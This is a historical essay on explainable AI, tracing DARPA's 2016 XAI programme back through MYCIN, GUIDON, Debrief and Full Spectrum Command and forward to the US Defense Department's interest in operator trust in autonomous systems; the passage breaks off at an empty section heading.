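# The origins of explainable AI as a research movement: DARPA's 2016 programme and what followed

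## Opaque models and how DARPA funds research

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research on making the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. The subject is about as old as the first AI programs that gave advice, but much of its present form comes from the work of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. DARPA announced a programme called Explainable Artificial Intelligence in August 2016 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. By then most of the AI that attracted attention was machine learning, in which programs get their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by people, as older programs had.

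### The cat and the six questions

David Gunning, the programme's first manager, had a standard picture of the problem. Gunning, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research at DARPA*, a set of slides from late 2017 or after, showed a photograph going into a trained program and a line of text coming out: "This is a cat (p = .93)". The p is a probability, so the program rates the label "cat" as 93 per cent likely to be right. Next to the output stands a "user with a task", who is left with six questions:

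- Why did the program give this answer?
- Why did it not give a different one?
- In which cases does it get things right?
- In which cases does it go wrong?
- When is it safe to rely on it?
- How can the user put a mistake right?

The user can't answer any of those questions from the 0.93. A program might reach that figure because of the animal's whiskers, or because of a sofa in the background that appeared in most of the cat pictures it learned from, and the user would see the same number either way.

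The other half of the picture, headed "Tomorrow", shows the output Gunning wanted. The program still labels the photograph a cat, but also lists the animal's fur, whiskers and claws and shows part of the image as evidence. Six statements, such as "I understand why" and "I know when to trust you", replace the user's six questions. The last statement does not fully answer its question, because the user asked how to correct an error and "I know why you erred" covers only the cause.

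The six questions predate the cat example. Gunning (2016) listed them all in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, his slides for a meeting with would-be applicants on 11 August 2016, but the program's output there was just a "decision or recommendation". He also put "(perhaps)" after the aim of helping users correct mistakes. The cat example reappeared in 2019 in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, where Gunning and Aha described the work for a general AI readership.

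### Why a neural network gives no readable reason

The program in the picture is a neural network, which is a long calculation arranged in layers. A photograph enters as a list of numbers that record the colour at each point. Each unit in a layer multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds up the results together with a constant, and puts the sum through a simple fixed function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

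Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The last layer produces one number for each possible label, and "cat" gets 0.93.

The weights start out random. During training, the computer runs the network on a photograph that a person has already labelled and measures how far the output is from the right answer. It then uses calculus to find which way to change each weight to reduce the error, and moves each weight a tiny step in that direction. It repeats this with a great many photographs. Engineers choose the layers and the training procedure, but they don't choose the weights or tell the network to look for whiskers. According to a 2016 seminar announcement at CERN, deep learning (networks with many layers) differed from earlier methods in its "ability to learn the entire perception process from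 end to end".

Training a neural network produces a file of millions of numbers, called weights. An engineer with full access to the file could print every weight and, with enough patience, redo the arithmetic for a picture of a cat by hand, but she still couldn't explain why the network gave its answer. Usually no single weight stands for "whisker". Whatever the network has learned about whiskers is spread across many units, and the same weights help it judge both cats and lorries. Researchers call this a black-box model because people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow its reasoning.

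A decision tree, the usual contrast to an opaque model, reaches a verdict through a branching series of questions. A lender's tree might refuse any applicant who missed a payment last year and, for everyone else, check whether the loan is more than a third of their income. The path from the first question to the verdict is the reason for the decision, and a bank clerk can read it aloud. A tree can be learned from data, with the training procedure picking the questions that best separate past good loans from bad ones, so learning does not by itself make a model opaque. Some trees are unreadable, though. A tree with ten thousand branches is too large for anyone to follow, and even a small one would be hard to understand if it tested whether point 4,017 of a photograph was brighter than some threshold.

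DARPA wanted explanations for two kinds of machine learning, classification and reinforcement learning. In classification, a model learns from correctly labelled examples to assign each input to one of a fixed set of labels, such as "cat" or "dog" for pictures. A reinforcement learning program learns without right answers to copy, by acting, often in a simulation, and adjusting itself to collect more of a numerical reward. The result is a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. Explaining a policy has an added difficulty, because an action such as a drone's turn to the left may make sense only in view of what the drone will do a minute later.

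### Interpretability and explanation

Interpretability is the property of a model that lets a person follow how it gets from input to output. An explanation is something a person receives, such as a sentence or a marked-up picture, that helps her understand the model or something it did. For an inherently interpretable model, which is simple or structured enough to follow directly, the two are nearly the same because the model can serve as its own explanation. The standard example is a short list of if-then rules.

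Explaining a black-box model takes a second method, which an engineer runs on the model after training. The result is called a post hoc explanation. One common kind is the saliency map, a picture marking which parts of the input most affected the output. Post hoc explanations can be wrong because they are estimates of the model's calculation, whereas the path through the loan tree is the calculation that produced the verdict.

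Explanations can also be local, covering one decision, or global, covering the whole model. In the loan example, one applicant's path is local and the full tree is global. Post hoc methods can be either. A saliency map covers one photograph, while an engineer who wants a global account can train a small tree to imitate the network's answers and read the tree instead, hoping that the imitation is close. Gunning's first two questions call for local explanations. The next three, on success, failure and trust, are about the whole model, and a user could collect a hundred local explanations without being able to answer them. The sixth asks how to change the model, which an explanation may or may not show.

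Authors do not use these words consistently. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) reviewed more than fifty surveys to merge their vocabularies. Its glossary has separate entries for explicability, explainability, transparency, interpretability and comprehensibility. Interpretability requires a person to understand what the model is for as well as how it works, which is more than many readers would expect. Schwalbe and Finzel count a structured model, such as a decision tree, as needing no further explanation only while a person can still cope with its complexity.

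Gunning and Aha wrote that DARPA chose "explainable" over "interpretable", "comprehensible" and "transparent" because it wanted people to understand systems through effective explanations, and because the teams were interested in the psychology of explanation. Under this usage, interpretable models were one of several ways to make a system explainable. DARPA also defined an explainable system broadly, as one that explains its rationale, describes its strengths and weaknesses, and conveys how it will behave in future. Schwalbe and Finzel define the field more narrowly, as research on explaining an AI system's decision. Their definition would cover a program that perfectly explained why it identified each cat but gave its user no idea which photographs would fool it, while DARPA's would not.

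### How DARPA runs a programme

President Eisenhower founded the agency in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. It has no laboratories. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), about a hundred programme managers spend roughly three billion dollars a year, mainly through contracts. In the 2020 financial year, companies did 62 per cent of the work and universities 18 per cent. DARPA calls these contractors "performers".

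DARPA's research depends almost entirely on its programme managers, who come from universities, companies or other parts of government and stay only a few years. DARPA (2016), the agency's account of its own methods, gave the usual stay as four or five years and described the expiry date on each manager's badge as a constant reminder. The agency's recruitment page, *What is a Program Manager?*, gives two years with a possible extension to four. Managers have unusual freedom during that time. At the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of basic research, managers generally inherit programmes and must put proposals before panels of outside experts. The Congressional Research Service explains that DARPA managers create their own programmes and may skip the panels, although the agency's leadership must approve their plans. Managers also set milestones in advance and can end work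 that misses them.

Critics of this arrangement, cited in the same report, complain that rapid turnover leaves the agency with little memory of what it has already tried, and that managers who recruit their own successors keep drawing on the same circle of researchers. Gunning himself served three terms at DARPA, according to *David Gunning*, a staff page of ARPA-H, the US health research agency he joined in 2025. DARPA's staff list dates the start of the relevant term to December 2015, when he arrived from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. XAITK, the website of the software toolkit that came out of the programme, dates the programme's formulation to 2015. If both dates are right, the idea either took shape in the first weeks of that term or was already circulating before he arrived. By May 2022, the U.S. Department of Defense's *XAI* (2022) page listed Matt Turek, not Gunning, as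 project lead.

DARPA made the programme public with a call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), numbered DARPA-BAA-16-53 and dated 10 August. The meeting for applicants took place the next day, and full proposals were due on 1 November. In his slides for the meeting, Gunning expected eight to twelve teams to build explainable systems, at $800,000 to $2 million per team per year, and one team to work on the psychology of explanation. The teams building systems would together receive between $6.4 million and $24 million a year, less than one per cent of DARPA's budget even at the top of the range. Gunning and Aha later counted eleven such teams, plus the psychology team.

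After teams competed for funding, DARPA planned to evaluate their work in two phases. In the first, lasting 18 months, each team would demonstrate its system on test problems of its own choosing. In the second, lasting 30 months, all teams would work on common problems. Without common problems, the systems would have been hard to compare, because a team that picks its own problem can pick one that suits its method. For the same reason, the government assigned the evaluator's job to the Naval Research Laboratory instead of opening it to competition.

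The evaluator was never completely separate from the teams. Under the call, the evaluator was to work with them during the first phase to define the common problems and measures for the second. Gunning and Aha write that, for the first-phase tests, the laboratory supplied a template, which the teams used to design and run their own experiments.

DARPA programmes end on a date fixed in advance, and the agency then moves its money elsewhere. DARPA's 2016 web page *Our Research* gave their average length as three to five years, with about 250 programmes running at once. When a programme ends, the work that its funded teams have published or handed over remains. DARPA's October 2016 programme page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, promised a library of software modules that others could refine for military or commercial use. This way of working does not oblige any armed service to adopt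 the result.

### Timeline, 1975 to 2026

The abbreviation XAI predates the programme by more than a decade. Schwalbe and Finzel trace it to a 2004 paper by Michael van Lent and colleagues, and they repeat a claim from a 2018 survey by Adadi and Berrada that the term became popular after DARPA published its paper on XAI. They identify that paper as Gunning and Aha's, which appeared a year after the survey, so if DARPA did popularise the term, it must have done so through something earlier, such as the 2016 call.

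| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1975 | Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan publish the earliest work on explanation that DARPA cites in the 2016 call. It concerns an expert system, a program that reasons from hand-written rules. |
| 1992 | Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik present ways of visualising a neural network's decisions, an early attempt listed by Schwalbe and Finzel. |
| 2004 | Van Lent and colleagues use the abbreviation XAI. |
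| December 2015 | Gunning joins DARPA. |
| 10 August 2016 | DARPA issues the call for proposals. |
| May 2017 | The four-year programme starts. |
| May 2018 | The teams demonstrate their first systems. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation takes effect and gives companies a legal motive to explain automated decisions. |
| Autumn 2018 | The first formal evaluations take place. |
| 2019 | Cynthia Rudin argues for inherently interpretable models in place of opaque ones. Tim Miller publishes a review of what the social sciences know about explanation. |
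| 2021 | The programme ends. |
| 2022 to 2026 | Researchers go on testing explanations on people. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the internal computations of a trained network, grows up beside the older methods. |

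## Explanation in expert systems and military simulations, 1975 to 2006

Researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN, the expert system that Shortliffe and Buchanan wrote about in 1975, to help doctors choose antibiotics. A doctor typed in facts about a patient with a serious infection such as meningitis, and MYCIN identified which organisms might be causing it and recommended drugs. It used about 450 if-then rules, which its developers wrote over four years of work with physicians.

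### Asking MYCIN why and how

The developers expected doctors to accept advice more readily from a program that could explain it, so they made explanation part of the design from the start. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a chapter that Scott, Clancey and colleagues revised from a 1977 paper, describes how the explanations worked.

MYCIN reasons backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looks up the rules that could settle the organism's identity and checks the conditions of each one. If a condition is still unknown, finding it out becomes a new goal, with rules of its own. Where MYCIN has no rule that could supply a fact, it asks the doctor. By the fifteenth question of one sample consultation, the chain of goals looked like this:

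```
Goal: identify organism 1
  Rule 003 needs the organism's category
    Rule 037 needs to know where the patient caught the infection
      No rule supplies this, so ask the doctor (question 15)
```

Question 15 was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. A doctor who wondered what that had to do with anything could type WHY, and the screen would show Rule 037, with the conditions that MYCIN had already settled apart from the one it was asking about. Shortened and put into plainer words, the answer was:

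```
Purpose:        find the category of organism 1
Already known:  gram-negative, rod-shaped, facultative
Still to check: infection caught outside hospital
If so:          category is Enterobacteriaceae (0.8)
Also:           identity is Pseudomonas aeruginosa (0.1)
Source:         Rule 037
```

Gram-negative bacteria do not retain the dye in a standard laboratory stain, facultative bacteria can grow with or without oxygen, and the Enterobacteriaceae are the family that includes *E. coli*.

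The 0.8 is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly one should believe the conclusion if all the rule's conditions definitely hold. Conditions were often uncertain, so MYCIN multiplied the rule's factor by the certainty of its weakest condition. It had inferred with a certainty of only 0.8 that this organism was facultative, so Rule 037 would support its main conclusion at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Certainty factors are looser than probabilities. In another sample consultation, MYCIN gave a single organism 0.74 for *E. coli* and 0.7 for *Bacteroides*, which could not both be probabilities of its identity because they add up to more than 1.

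Typing WHY again moved the doctor up the chain of reasoning. MYCIN needed the category to identify the organism, and the screen now showed Rule 003. Typing HOW moved the doctor down the chain. MYCIN cited Rule 027 when the doctor asked how it knew that the organism was facultative. For the stain, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

MYCIN's method of explanation was fairly simple. During the consultation, the program stored a tree of its goals, the rules it tried for each, and the condition that had blocked any rule that failed. It answered WHY by moving up the tree and HOW by moving down it. The developers had built all the rules from about 60 standard parts, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule into English without anyone writing an explanation for it. Doctors could also type questions in ordinary English, such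 as why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus. To answer this kind of question, the program looked for rules that would have led to the rejected conclusion and named the condition that had blocked them.

MYCIN could therefore answer the first two of Gunning's six questions (why it gave this answer and why it didn't give another) about forty years before he put them on a slide. Its answers were also accurate, because it displayed the rules that had produced the result. But a doctor would have learned little from them about when MYCIN tended to be wrong.

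### Rules without reasons

William Clancey, who joined the MYCIN project in 1975, tried to use its rules to teach medical students. His program, GUIDON, was running by early 1979. *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring* describes how a student played the consulting physician on a case that MYCIN had already solved, asking for facts and proposing diagnoses, while GUIDON compared the student's reasoning with MYCIN's. Much of the funding for the next six years came from the military. *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (Clancey, 1986) lists the Office of Naval Research, DARPA and the Army Research Institute as funders.

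A failed exchange between GUIDON and a student changed Clancey's mind about MYCIN's rules. The patient was 34 and had some tentative signs of meningitis. The student suggested *Neisseria meningitidis*, a common cause of the disease, and gave the patient's age as the reason. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for *Neisseria*, although one of MYCIN's rules linked *Neisseria* to patients between 15 and 55. MYCIN could not apply that rule until it had established that the patient had meningitis and that the cause was bacterial. Because the rule had not yet been applied, GUIDON treated the patient's age as irrelevant.

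GUIDON could not do better because the rule did not mark age as the condition that pointed to *Neisseria*. Under another rule, a patient who is over 17 and an alcoholic may have a *Diplococcus* infection. The age condition in that rule only stops the program from asking whether a small child drinks. MYCIN stored both age conditions in the same way, so a student reading the two rules would already have to know some medicine to tell which one pointed to the organism.

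In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, a version of a 1983 article, Clancey traced the trouble to knowledge that the rules had never contained. His best-known example is a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth, but none of that was in MYCIN, so asking WHY could not reveal it. The omission also matters outside teaching, because a doctor who knows that the rule protects a child's teeth also knows to break it when the infection might otherwise kill the child.

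The order of MYCIN's questions was just as hard to justify. The system tried the rules for each goal in numerical order, which was the order in which they had been entered. It asked about alcohol before steroids because Rule 535 came before Rule 543, an explanation that was accurate but useless to someone learning to diagnose. Clancey also found that the certainty factors generally combined the likelihood of a diagnosis with the consequences of missing it, but the doctor saw only a single number.

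Clancey sorted the knowledge missing from MYCIN into three kinds: support, the reasons behind a rule; structure, how diseases and findings are grouped; and strategy, the plan for what to consider next. NEOMYCIN, his rebuilt version of the program, held the strategy in separate, general rules. Under one of these rules, the program looked into any unusual causes of the disease it was considering. For bacterial meningitis, these causes were stored as a list of organisms. The program could then explain its next question by stating a general principle, whereas MYCIN could give only a rule number. Clancey needed many hours with the people who wrote the original rules to work out what each condition was for.

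Clancey did not conclude that MYCIN should have reasoned from causes. Doctors often could not say why a rule they trusted was correct, or took so long to think of a reason that they clearly had not used it to reach the diagnosis. Experts skip steps that are the same in every case, and a program that worked through all of them would be slow. This was awkward for anyone who equated explanation with a record of the reasoning, because the reasons a student needs may play no part in the expert's decision and may not even be true. Clancey mentions that medical students learned to associate low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by imagining the bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists had since discredited the story, but it still helped students remember the rule.

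William Swartout and his colleagues came to a similar view of traces. Summing up this work in *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*, Johnson (1994) cited Swartout and Johanna Moore alongside Clancey for the finding that paraphrased rules usually make poor explanations. They give too much detail about the program and too little about the subject or the reasons for the design. If whoever wrote a rule never recorded the reason for it, even a complete log of the program's steps will not contain that reason.

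Swartout and Moore proposed recording the reasons before anyone wrote the rules. Core, Lane and colleagues (2006) describe the method in *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*. People write down facts about the subject and general strategies for solving its problems, and an automatic program writer builds the expert system from them. For tetracycline, the facts would include its effect on teeth, and a strategy might be to avoid drugs that do lasting damage. The program writer would derive the ban from these, and an explanation could retrace the derivation.

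However, the developers had to build the whole system this way. They could still write explanations by hand for parts of a program that the stored knowledge did not cover, but a later change to the program could leave those explanations describing something it no longer did.

### Simulated pilots and soldiers

Military simulations raised the same difficulty. By the 1990s the US armed forces were using computer-controlled aircraft and troops to test tactics and weapons and to train people, and they needed to know that the simulated forces behaved as real ones would. Johnson pointed out that watching from outside was a poor check, because a pilot's actions depend on how he understands the situation. With his system, Debrief, a simulated fighter pilot could be questioned after its mission, much as an officer debriefs a real one. Part of the funding came from ARPA, as DARPA was then called, and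 from the Naval Research Laboratory, which later evaluated the XAI programme.

In Johnson's example, the simulated pilot meets an unknown aircraft, learns that it is hostile and shoots it down. Debrief prints a summary of the mission, and the user selects a line, "I started using my weapons", and asks for an explanation. Debrief then proceeds by experiment:

1. It restores the situation in which the pilot program made the decision.
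2. It runs the decision again, cut off from the simulator, to check that the same choice comes out.
3. It takes away one fact about the situation and runs the decision once more.
4. If the choice changes, the fact counts as a reason. Debrief repeats the test with other facts and turns the reasons into sentences.

To explain the weapons decision, Debrief reran it seven times with altered facts. The decision depended on several facts, including that the pilot had chosen its path of approach and that the rules of engagement allowed it to attack. Debrief also reported that the pilot might have flown closer in slightly different circumstances. The user could then ask why the pilot believed that the rules of engagement allowed an attack, and learn that it had identified the other aircraft electronically, that a radar plane had confirmed the identification, and that the aircraft was hostile.

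Debrief avoided unreadable traces by reporting only the facts on which a choice depended, and none of the more than 6,000 rules that fired in a typical mission. It also saved the results of its experiments, so that it could explain similar decisions later with fewer runs. But because it removed facts one at a time, it could miss some reasons. If either of two facts would have been enough for a decision, removing one changed nothing, so Debrief reported neither. Johnson noted that it could also miss when a decision depended on the absence of something, unless the programmers had explicitly recorded it as unknown. The method also does not supply the reasons that Clancey found missing. Applied to MYCIN, it would show that the child's age was the reason for rejecting tetracycline, but not that the drug can stain developing teeth.

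Johnson tried Debrief on US Naval Reserve fighter pilots during its development. He reported that the explanations were extremely helpful for checking the simulated pilot's behaviour and building confidence in it. The pilots also kept asking why the simulated pilot believed what it did, so he added questions about beliefs. The trials were informal, and Johnson gives no number of pilots, no scores, and no comparison with pilots who judged the behaviour without explanations.

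A decade later, *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) gave the work the name that DARPA would later use. It described Full Spectrum Command, a training game that the University of Southern California and a games company had made for the US Army. The player, a captain in charge of about 120 soldiers in a town, gives orders to platoons, and the game's AI breaks each order into smaller tasks. For example, a platoon told to clear a building sends one squad to secure the outside while others go in, floor by floor and room by room. After so many steps, players could lose track of how their orders led to what the soldiers did. Some might decide that their orders made no difference, or blame the AI for a defeat that was their own fault.

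Van Lent and colleagues called the part of the game that dealt with this "Explainable AI (XAI)". It kept a log of tasks, units and shots, which ran to thousands or tens of thousands of entries for a mission. In the review afterwards, the player could stop the replay, click on a soldier and choose from five questions about his platoon:

- What is its mission?
- How far has it got?
- How is it organised?
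- How many soldiers does it have?
- How much ammunition is left?

The program looked up the platoon's state at that moment and put the details into a ready-made sentence. It might report that 2nd platoon had 25 soldiers, two of them dead and one wounded.

The list does not include "why". The system's designers acknowledged that it could not tell a captain why he should secure the outside of a building before the assault, because the game stored the order of the steps but not the reason for it. They suggested giving a planning program the basic principles of the task so that it could work out the steps and retrace its reasoning. Swartout and his colleagues had already done something similar for expert systems.

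The designers had also removed answers to questions about squads and smaller teams, partly to keep captains focused on their platoons and partly because the answers showed soldiers departing from Army doctrine. The second reason is a little strange, because exposing such behaviour was much of what Johnson's pilots had valued in Debrief.

In the Army Research Institute's 2003 evaluation of the game, 60 per cent of the soldiers thought it had high training value and 18 per cent thought it had little or none. The results did not cover the explanations, so the system that introduced the abbreviation XAI went into use without a published test of whether they helped. By the time of the 2004 paper, about a fifth of the instructors on the Army's course for infantry captains were using the game.

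In 2006, Core and colleagues credited the 2004 team with coining the term "explainable artificial intelligence". Michael van Lent belonged to both groups, so he was partly crediting his own work, although Schwalbe and Finzel also point to the 2004 paper. Core and colleagues criticised the 2004 system and Debrief because each worked only with the AI it was designed for. They wanted an explanation system that developers could connect to different simulators.

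In this design, a database holds the simulator's records and a description of how its characters behave. A separate program turns the user's question into a database query and the result into English. How much the system can explain depends on what the simulator stores. Suppose soldiers always throw a grenade into a room before they enter it. If the simulator stores this as a fixed sequence, the system can report that the grenade came first but not what it was for. If the simulator stores the conditions and effects of each action, the system can import them and explain the grenade's purpose. Otherwise an expert has to write the purposes by hand, and somebody has to rewrite them whenever the behaviour changes.

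Core and colleagues connected the design to an Army combat simulator and then to a negotiation exercise, in which a student plays a captain who must persuade a doctor to move his clinic out of a dangerous area. In the sample session, the captain lets slip that an attack is coming, and the doctor ends the talks. Afterwards the student asks the doctor what went wrong. The doctor replies that he no longer trusted the captain and, when asked a further question, explains that the captain had committed himself to something the doctor thought undesirable.

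This system could answer some "why" questions, but people had done much of the work beforehand. Of the hundreds of rules that governed the doctor's conversation and reasoning, the developers had prepared only those about trust. They had also marked by hand the points in the conversation that the student was meant to learn from. On evaluation, they said only that they planned one with the Army Research Institute.

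### DARPA's version of the history

Gunning covered this earlier work in two paragraphs of the 2016 call. In his account, early AI systems reasoned with symbols that people could more or less read, and a trace of their steps could serve as the basis for an explanation. His examples included MYCIN, the work of Swartout's group, Debrief and Full Spectrum Command. But such systems were "too expensive to build" and "too brittle" for the real world. Machine learning worked better but was harder to explain, so the need for explanation was partly a result of AI's success.

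The early literature supports the complaint that expert systems were expensive to build and brittle. MYCIN's rules took years to write, and Clancey describes a case they could not have handled. Freak winds once carried *Coccidioides*, a fungus of California's San Joaquin Valley, to the area around San Francisco, where it caused meningitis in people who had never been to the valley. Doctors could work this out because they understood how the disease spreads, but MYCIN, which had only its rules, could not have.

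The two paragraphs omit that readable rules had not been enough either. The call says that researchers put significant work into making the early systems explainable, but it doesn't say what they found lacking in a trace, and it doesn't cite Clancey there. A reader could easily conclude that AI systems had once been able to explain their reasoning and that the field lost this ability when it adopted machine learning.

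Clancey later joined the DARPA programme's psychology team and co-wrote a review for DARPA, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019). The review restored tutoring programs to the history of explanation, alongside expert systems. It treated explanation as something people reach by exploring a system and exchanging questions and answers with it. It recommended measuring how well a person and a machine perform together, rather than testing either alone. It also recommended that XAI researchers describe their experiments as fully as psychologists do, including the participants, instructions and control conditions. None of the papers on Debrief, Full Spectrum Command and the reusable design would have met that reporting standard.

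Gunning's call asked for a dialogue in which users could explore an explanation in depth. Tutoring also involves finding out what the user already knows. MYCIN printed the same rule for a professor as for a first-year student, whereas GUIDON estimated which rules each student knew and used that estimate to decide what to bring up next. The call allowed that a good dialogue might involve modelling the user, but ruled out research on user modelling for its own sake. In 2021 Clancey and Robert Hoffman published an article on research standards for XAI, subtitled "Lessons from intelligent tutoring systems". Clancey lists it among his contributions to the programme in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*.

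## Why the US military wanted explanations, 2012 to 2016

DARPA's 2016 call contains only a few paragraphs on why the military needed explainable AI. Officials and advisers elsewhere in the Defense Department had been writing for four years about people who had to rely on partly independent machines. They wrote mostly about drones and weapons, and at first they asked for better testing and training, not for explanations.

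### The 2012 directive on weapons

In November 2012 the Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, its policy on weapons that can select or attack targets with some independence. According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), no country had announced a policy on fully autonomous weapons before. The directive's main rule requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

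The directive lets machines choose targets, other than people, when they are defending a crewed vehicle or base against very fast or very numerous attacks. A weapon outside the permitted categories needs the approval of three senior officials before development and again before use. David Gunning later described the directive as something close to a ban, which it is not. Silicon Republic's *I've worked enough with the US military* (2019) reported him as saying that the department would not build any fully autonomous lethal weapon.

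The directive also required an interface that trained operators could easily understand, with "traceable feedback on system status" and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Such a display might show a missile battery's crew that the radar was working, that the battery was in automatic mode and which object it was tracking. But the rules did not require it to show why the software had classed the object as a missile and not an airliner. Scharre (2023) notes that the demand for technologies "explainable by relevant personnel" is new in the 2023 version.

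The department relied on testing to make sure that the software classified objects correctly. After any change, engineers had to check that critical safety features still worked and look for new operating states, which also needed testing. This is practical when engineers can list a program's possible states, but much harder when the program continues to learn, because its behaviour keeps changing.

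People who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must also do so "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war. The directive therefore made people responsible, but it did not connect that responsibility to any explanation from the machine. It excluded unarmed, unmanned vehicles and did not cover software for sorting intelligence, which is not a weapon. In TechTalks' *Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence*, an interview from January 2019, Gunning called lethal autonomy a separate policy question that DARPA did not get involved in. He asked readers to think instead of the many non-lethal tasks for which the military would want AI.

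### Operators who did not trust their drones

A few months before the directive, the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice, had looked at why the armed forces made so little use of autonomy. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), said the services were neglecting functions that already worked, such as automatic landing, flying a route between set points, and returning to base after losing contact. One obstacle was a "lack of trust among operators" that an unmanned system would do what it was supposed to.

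The board mostly blamed haste. Commanders urgently needed drones and robots, above all to find roadside bombs and watch large areas, so the military deployed them without enough training or support. Many crews first learned to use the systems in combat, and the systems had bypassed the formal test process. The board also blamed poor design and complex software, and linked platforms with more autonomy to deaths from friendly fire.

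To address this, the board wanted better ways to test autonomous systems, training that would "explicitly build trust" in them, and a clearer division of work between the person and the computer. When it summarised its findings, it did not ask for machines that could explain themselves. The 2012 study is therefore weak evidence of a need for XAI, though it is good evidence of distrust. Flying between set points does not require a neural network, so an engineer could have read the program that did it, but the pilots would still have been using a system they had never practised with.

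The board did use the phrase "black box", but in a different sense, to mean a sealed part that engineers fit to a vehicle. Lawfare's *Defense Science Board on Autonomous Systems* quotes its warning that treating autonomy as "a widget or 'black box'" gives commanders an "us versus the computer" attitude. The board wanted designers to think about the vehicle and its operator together.

### Teams of people and machines

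By 2015 the department's leaders had made such teams part of their strategy. Secretary of Defense Chuck Hagel had announced a "Third Offset Strategy" in November 2014. An offset uses technology to make up for an opponent's strengths, such as greater numbers. The United States had done this with battlefield nuclear weapons in the 1950s and with precision-guided weapons from the 1970s. Russia and China were now acquiring guided weapons too, so the department wanted a new advantage.

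Robert Work, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, was the plan's main public advocate. In the Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum* transcript from November 2015, he called "human-machine collaboration and combat teaming" the big idea, with the purpose of "allowing a machine to help humans make better decisions faster". He liked to cite a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with three personal computers had beaten both grandmasters and chess machines. In spring 2016, Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* quoted him on a "new era" of human-machine teams.

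In *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, a December 2015 speech, Work (2015) listed five building blocks for the strategy, starting with "autonomous deep learning systems". He expected them to find early signs of covert operations, such as the unmarked soldiers Russia had sent into Ukraine. He also described Coherence Out of Chaos, a programme at the agency that handles satellite imagery, which sorted incoming data and directed human analysts to what deserved a closer look. Work did not ask how the analysts would know why the software had picked one item over another. DARPA would soon use an analyst in much the same situation as its first example of someone who needed an explanation.

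He also wanted machines to act faster than people could. He believed that only humans should decide when to use lethal force, but he accepted machines that defend against very fast attacks. His example was Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system, which does not intercept missiles that it calculates will land on open ground. He also mentioned two DARPA projects that would let an aircraft deal with an unfamiliar enemy signal during the mission, instead of bringing a recording home for engineers to study. Nobody has time to read an explanation while a missile is in the air, although one could be useful afterwards. Both users in DARPA's call had that time. One was an analyst working through recommendations, and the other was an operator testing a vehicle before deciding on its future missions.

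Some people in defence were starting to ask why a machine did what it did. C4ISRNET (2016) quoted a speaker at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, who wondered in January 2016 how anyone would know "what's in the vehicle's mind". The fullest discussion came from the Defense Science Board, which had begun a second study of autonomy in November 2014. Work relied on the study in his speeches, saying that the board's members could not prove AI had reached a turning point but all believed it had. The board finished gathering evidence in August 2015 and published its findings in June 2016, two months before DARPA's call.

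The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) opens its recommendations by calling trust "core" to wider use of autonomy. This time the board tied trust to how machines reason. It said the "reasoning" of some techniques, including deep neural networks, might follow "a strikingly different path" from a person's. It also worried about systems that kept learning after they were tested. And it wanted every machine to be auditable, with a record of the reasoning behind its actions that people could understand afterwards.

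The board asked for explanations in several places:

- Planning systems should justify their recommendations to commanders, who would otherwise struggle to keep up with the pace at which the systems revised a plan.
- A vehicle should be able to say what it was doing and why, because a person who suddenly has to take over from a machine usually can't work out the problem in time.
- The person should be able to explain things to the machine as well, for example when an order was vague or the situation had changed.

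It also suggested giving human teammates a machine's training history, which they could use much as soldiers use rank and service record to judge a new colleague. The history would help people anticipate the machine's behaviour, but it would not explain any particular decision.

The board was less certain about whether explanations would work. It listed, among the difficult questions it had faced, whether people would trust autonomous systems more if each one had a "black box" audit trail that could explain its actions. The board used "black box" to mean something like an aircraft's flight recorder, almost the opposite of what DARPA meant by it. In its formal recommendation on engineering, the board asked for modular software, good data, testing and deliberate attempts to break the system, but not for explanations.

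The board had also changed its view of trust. In 2012 it mainly complained that operators had too little trust. In 2016 it warned that "over-trust or under-trust" would lead people to misuse a system, although it still spoke of "building warfighter trust" when it proposed demonstrations. DARPA's phrase "appropriately trust" reflects the same concern about too much or too little trust. The board and DARPA may have had a common source. The board cited a 2013 article by Robert Hoffman and colleagues at the start of its chapter on trust, and Hoffman later worked on the psychology of explanation for DARPA. However, the call's technical text and reference list mention neither the board's studies nor the 2012 directive. The documents show that similar ideas were circulating in the department, but not that DARPA took the programme from them.

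### The analyst and her false alarms

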